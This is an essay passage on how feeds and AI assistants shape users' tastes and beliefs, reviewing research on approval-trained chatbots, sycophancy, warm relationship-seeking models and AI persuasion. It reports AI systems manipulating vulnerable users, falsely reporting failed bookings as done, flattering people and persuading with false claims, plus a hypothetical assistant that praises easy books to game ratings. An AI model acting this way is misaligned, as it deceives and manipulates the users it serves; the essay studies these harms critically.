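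Turning off a recommendation algorithm does not undo all its effects, because people keep following the accounts it led them to, as The News Minute notes of the earlier X experiment. To make those effects easier to reverse, a feed could keep a list of everything a user followed or saved on its recommendation and let her remove it all at once. This would restore her feed, but her taste might not return to what it was.

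I think the choice of aim is the most important of the three. A feed that recommends French films is helping the language learner with her own plan if she asked for them, but it is steering her if the company decided they would be good for her, however good the films are. If hardly anyone makes this choice, though, offering it does little to justify the default the company sets. For users who never choose, a modest amount of varied exploration is easier to defend than a push towards one subject.

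How a system responds when the user says no also helps to distinguish widening taste from steering it. If the pop listener gives jazz a fair hearing and goes back to pop, a service that aims to widen her taste has succeeded, but one that measures its success by jazz plays has a reason to keep pushing. The YouTube nudge would count as steering if it were permanent, because the extension played another news video every ten minutes whether or not the person had shown any interest in the recommendations. An engineer could fix that by making it stop after, say, thirty ignored suggestions and ask before starting again.

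## Applying the tests to AI assistants

The browser extension that kept playing news videos had no way to ask people whether they wanted more news. An AI assistant can ask, and users can answer in their own words. This makes some of the six questions easier to answer and others harder.

### How an assistant differs from a feed

| | Feed | Assistant | What the difference makes easier |
|---|---|---|---|
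| Content | Picks existing items | Writes its own | Both legitimate influence and manipulation |
| Reasons | Seldom gives any | Explains and argues | Both |
| Evidence about the user | Clicks and viewing time | Requests, worries and objections | Both |
| Memory | A record of behaviour | Facts about her life, usable on any subject | Both |
| Action | Orders a list | Books, buys and searches for her | Both, though she may not see what it did |
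| Her goals | Guesses them from behaviour | Can ask what she wants to become | Mostly legitimate influence |
| Outside scrutiny | Many people see the same posts | Usually only she and the company see the exchange | Manipulation |

A feed can offer the language learner only the French films that exist, and they may all be too hard for her. An assistant could write a scene at her level, explain the slang and make the next scene a little faster. It could also answer her objections one by one until she gave in, whereas a feed can only show her something else. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) calls this "feedback-loop tightening", a closer connection between what a system observes, how it adapts and how it next influences the user. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about the design of assistants and does not claim that assistants have larger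 effects than feeds.

Giving reasons seems to be the clearest improvement AI assistants offer. An assistant that tells the pop listener what to listen for in a bass line does what an older sister who loves jazz would do. But its explanation may have nothing to do with why it recommended the record, since an assistant that the company had trained to keep her subscribed could give the same one.

Li and colleagues distinguish several processes that count as memory. An assistant can adapt within one conversation, retrieve stored notes about the user in a later one, or change because the company retrains the model. A user can correct or delete stored notes if the company lets her, but she can't remove what a retrained model has learned from thousands of other people.

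Asking people about their goals should help with Ashton and Franklin's complaint that recommenders have no information about users' second-order preferences, but a single answer is weak evidence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over several days. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some had simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random.

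Wishes about films may be more or less stable than judgements about kidneys, but the same precaution of asking more than once applies. If the learner gives an uncharacteristic answer 15 percent of the time, an assistant that asks once will be wrong 15 percent of the time. If it asks on three separate days and goes by the majority, it will be wrong about 6 percent of the time, as long as the errors are independent.

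Repeated questions can also change the answer, and Kanwal and Tran treat asking itself as an influence. "Do you still want to struggle through French films?" and "Are you still hoping to enjoy French films?" ask about the same plan, but the first makes the plan easier to give up.

### Training on approval

Companies can train an assistant on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much as they train a recommender on clicks. In the best-known warning about this, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on feedback from simulated users, whose ratings came from another language model.

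In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs, and only 2 percent of users would reward it for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from details of their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change, presumably because few of their prompts resembled conversations with those users.

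In another setting, the assistant's booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of the trip, which was harder to detect.

The behaviour in the therapy setting meets the standard for manipulation, since the chatbot influenced simulated users through a weakness and training favoured this because it worked. But the researchers decided how these users would respond, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour.

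In April 2025, OpenAI released an over-agreeable update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

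Two changes to an AI assistant can pass separate tests but together make it favor flattery. Suppose a blunt answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total score is quality plus w times approval, the flattering answer scores higher when w is above 0.75. Two changes that each raise w from 0 to 0.4 would pass when tested separately, but together they raise it to 0.8, which is enough for the flattering answer to score higher.

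OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted.

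The episode confirms that a reward for approval can push a real product towards flattery. OpenAI didn't report whether susceptible users were flattered more, so the episode doesn't confirm the 2024 finding about targeting. The company said memory had made flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increases flattery in general.

Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and others in which people who used a sycophantic AI repeatedly over three weeks became less satisfied with real-world social interactions. They also describe a four-week trial by Fang and others that randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found no significant effects on the outcomes it measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

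### Four weeks with a friendlier assistant

The most detailed evidence on repeated use comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user's life, which the researchers call relationship-seeking behaviour.

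The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version of the model. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. For some, the model could also draw on their earlier conversations.

| Outcome, on a 0–100 scale | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
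| How helpful | No detectable difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the assistant as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

The warm versions became less engaging with use, while the cold ones became more engaging. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions wanted more AI companionship than the others did. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, as happens with habits that people keep up after the pleasure has faded. A separate group who talked to the model only once showed no such difference in demand a month later, so repetition seems to matter.

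These results come closer than the music and film studies to showing that a system changed what people want. But participants only reported an intention, and nobody checked whether they acted on it or still had it months later. The comparison was also between warm and cold versions, so it doesn't measure the effect of using an ordinary assistant rather than none.

Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects on both appeal and attachment, while very warm ones put people off. The researchers measured warmth on a scale where 0 is the unaltered Llama model and 1 is the warmest version. Of the levels they tested, 0.5 had the largest effects. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28.

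Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, even though participants could tell which versions had it. This is some evidence against the idea that memory gives an assistant its influence over people, at least over four weeks of short conversations.

Individual participants changed in different ways, which the average doesn't show. About 23 percent came to want the assistant more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. That estimate depends on how they classified each person's ratings, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the averages.

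A company that tested its assistant in a short trial would reach the wrong conclusion, because the warm versions have their largest advantage in the first session. Many companies train on preferences that people express after a single interaction. This myopic training could create a demand for companionship that nobody at the company intended. Whether that demand is bad for people also depends on whether participants were glad to have it, which the researchers didn't ask.

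### Out-arguing the experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that, unlike Kirk and colleagues', were trying to change people's minds. Their preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covers four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. It was first posted in June and has since been updated.

In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters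 did.

The debaters remained 4.1 points behind the AI even after coaching, in which they practised against it and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about 90 seconds before sending each one. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once.

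Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came from the amount of information the AI gave. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the restricted one made about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People also couldn't tell them apart, since whether they thought the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

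This weakens the case for treating reasons as a sign of legitimate influence. The participants were responding to arguments, which is how people ought to change their minds, but false arguments seem to have worked about as well as true ones. Bonicalzi and colleagues ask whether someone would have gone along with the influence given enough time and attention. That question matters here because long, instant replies leave less room to think of an objection. A company could slow its assistant down, but the slowed version was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

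The fourth experiment tested the AI against professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants repeated their ratings. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

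The models had instructions to persuade, which ordinary assistants usually don't have, and the subject was policy rather than taste. A good argument can convince someone that difficult novels are worth reading without making her enjoy them.

### Language models inside the feed

A company can also put a language model inside a recommender and tell it in plain words how to rank. Several of the researchers who ran the YouTube bots tested this in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026). They gave three language models summaries of 10 videos a real person had watched and of the 30 videos YouTube then suggested, and asked the models to reorder the suggestions. Their main analysis covers right-leaning viewing histories.

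When instructed only to personalize, all three models matched the viewer's recent topics better than YouTube did. They also ranked videos that fit the viewer's politics higher. In YouTube's order, such a video had a 50 percent chance of ranking above one that didn't fit, compared with between 59 and 71 percent in the models' orders.

The researchers then made the same comparison for conspiratorial or extreme videos. They also gave the models a second instruction, to broaden the range of views and demote such material.

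| Who ordered the list | Chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranks above another |
|---|---|
| YouTube | 48% |
| Models told only to personalize | 62%, 61% and 50% |
| Models told to broaden and demote | 29%, 43% and 24% |

The second instruction removed most of the gain in relevance, but the lists were still at least as relevant as YouTube's by the researchers' measures.

Nobody watched anything from these lists, so the study can show what a feed would offer but not how it would affect viewers. The labels are also rough, since human judges agreed with about 62 percent of the model's decisions to label a video conspiratorial or extreme.

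A system's objective is easier to read in a written instruction than in a table of weights, but an investigator has to test the instruction and the model together. The third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the same personalizing instruction as the other two and didn't promote extreme videos, for reasons the researchers couldn't observe.

Written instructions could help the language learner because she could write her own, such as "Offer me a French film first at weekends, and never a sitcom unless I ask." A language model can read a description of a taste she hasn't acquired yet, even though Tasteply couldn't place that taste on its map.

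### A reader who wants to enjoy serious novels

Suppose a reader tells her assistant in January that she wants to learn to enjoy serious novels. It recommends one book at a time, discusses it with her and asks her to rate it out of five. She abandons *Middlemarch* and gives it a 2. She gives a short family novel a 3 and a murder mystery a 5. The company trains the assistant on these ratings. By June it recommends mysteries almost every time and tells her that she has become a serious reader. Her ratings now average 4.6.

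Her ratings rose, but that could be because the books got easier or because the assistant praised each one before she rated it. To find out whether her taste changed, someone could give her ten pages of an unfamiliar, difficult novel and compare her response with her response to *Middlemarch* in January. If she now enjoys such pages, the mysteries may have been useful practice.

The best baseline is her own plan, together with an estimate of how far a good librarian's reading list would have taken her. Her January tastes can't serve as a baseline because she asked the assistant to change them. Bounded influence limits how far her taste may move, so it could stop the assistant from doing what she asked.

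The objective rewards the drift. If she would give a difficult novel a 2.5 and a mystery a 4.6, an assistant that maximizes her next rating will choose the mystery. The company could add a second question about whether the book brought her closer to her goal. Suppose the difficult novel scores 4.5 on that question and the mystery scores 2. An assistant that maximizes the sum of the two scores would then choose the difficult novel, which totals 7.0 to the mystery's 6.6.

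However, the assistant also writes what she reads before she answers. If it calls the mystery a landmark of modern fiction, she might give the book a 3.5 for progress, and the mystery would then win by 8.1 to 7.0. The television experiments showed that recommenders can also bias ratings by displaying a predicted score. An assistant has many more ways to bias them, and training will favour whichever ones work.

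The route decides between the possible verdicts:

| What the assistant does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Says that it is starting with mysteries because they are easier, raises the difficulty, and tells her if she stops progressing | Legitimate influence |
| Drifts towards mysteries because she rates them highly, and never mentions it | Neglect |
| Has learned that praise makes her accept mysteries as serious novels and stop asking for harder ones | Manipulation |

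The same sentence could appear in all three versions. "Put a book down if you aren't enjoying it" is advice many good teachers give, and it also gets rid of books that earn low ratings. An investigator could test whether the user's reasons affect the advice by telling a copy of the assistant something different, such as that her book club is discussing *Middlemarch* in the autumn. A system that responds to her reasons should help her through the book. If it still tells her to put the book down, her ratings are probably driving the advice. The investigator could also compare the assistant's advice with that of a copy trained without users' ratings.

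In June she may say she is happy with the mysteries. Her answer means more if she first sees her January request, a list of what she has read since, and an explanation of how her ratings affected the recommendations. She is still entitled to decide that she has had enough of serious novels, but she should make that decision on more than one evening because people's answers vary so much.

The drift looks easy to undo, since she can repeat her request or open *Middlemarch* again. Undoing it would be harder if the conversations had convinced her that she isn't the kind of person who enjoys such books.

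On these facts, the assistant at least neglected her interests, because it had her wish in writing and ignored it. The false praise makes manipulation a serious possibility, and comparing the assistant with a copy trained without ratings could confirm it.

Her January wish conflicts with her June ratings, and none of the eight notions of alignment is a reliable way to choose between them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that a general assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to agree on, instead of maximizing the satisfaction of a user's preferences. By that standard the answer is fairly clear, because a good tutor would tell her that the books had been getting easier.

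This works well here because she asked for something close to tutoring. A general assistant may also act as her bookseller or her companion on a bad evening, and a good companion might well recommend a mystery. The assistant would have to work out which role she wants, or ask.

### What the record of feeds can predict

Li and colleagues treat the history of social media as a warning. Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and reasonable, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them. A reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would approve them all. Li and colleagues argue that safety work neglects such harms because they build up slowly and have no single event to investigate.

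They don't claim that this is already happening, and they accept that repeated use can also help people learn or feel less lonely. They want research that follows people over time, which most tests of single replies don't do.

A sceptic can draw the opposite lesson from the same history. The filter bubble also had a plausible mechanism, and many people believed in it before anyone had tested it properly. When researchers tested it, they found modest effects or none on most of the attitudes they measured. Predictions about assistants depend on similar reasoning about mechanisms, so it would be sensible to expect smaller effects than the warnings suggest.

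Hackenburg and colleagues' own discussion gives the sceptic more support. People have limited time and existing opinions, and AI doesn't obviously change either. How often people encounter a message usually varies much more than how persuasive it is, so reach may matter more than persuasiveness. Their participants were also paid to have a long conversation about policy, which few people would choose to have with a campaign's chatbot.

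The sceptic is right that a plausible mechanism isn't enough, but weak effects from feeds don't limit how strong the effects of assistants can be. An assistant with access to the same catalogue can recommend everything a feed can, and it can also explain, argue, ask questions and reply, so the most influential possible assistant must be at least as influential as the most influential possible feed. The feed experiments measured particular feeds, usually by comparing them with other feeds, and never tested what conversation adds. They may also have missed effects that ranked feeds had already had on their users, as the X experiment suggested.

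None of this shows that assistants have large effects. A more capable assistant may not use its extra abilities to influence anyone, and people may learn to discount what it tells them. It may also replace a worse source of advice, so its overall effect could be good. Memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial, although it had seemed an obvious source of influence.

The persuasion results don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The AI's effect was 12.9 points after the conversation and 1.9 points about ten months later. If it faded by the same proportion each month, about 83 percent of it remained from one month to the next. If the AI talked to the same person every month and each conversation added a full 12.9 points to what was left, the total would level off at about 74 points, which is hard to believe on a 100-point scale. If each conversation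 only restored what had faded, the total would never exceed 12.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether the effects accumulate.

A trial could also measure what conversation adds to recommendations. Researchers would recruit people who want to enjoy serious novels and give everyone access to the same 200 books. One group would get a ranked list that adapts to their ratings. The other would get the same recommendations from an assistant that also discusses the books with them. Both groups would take the test with unfamiliar pages after six months, and again some months after losing access to their system.

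This kind of trial would be most informative with people who have rarely used an assistant, because the effects of earlier use would not obscure the result. Such people are getting harder to find. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year.
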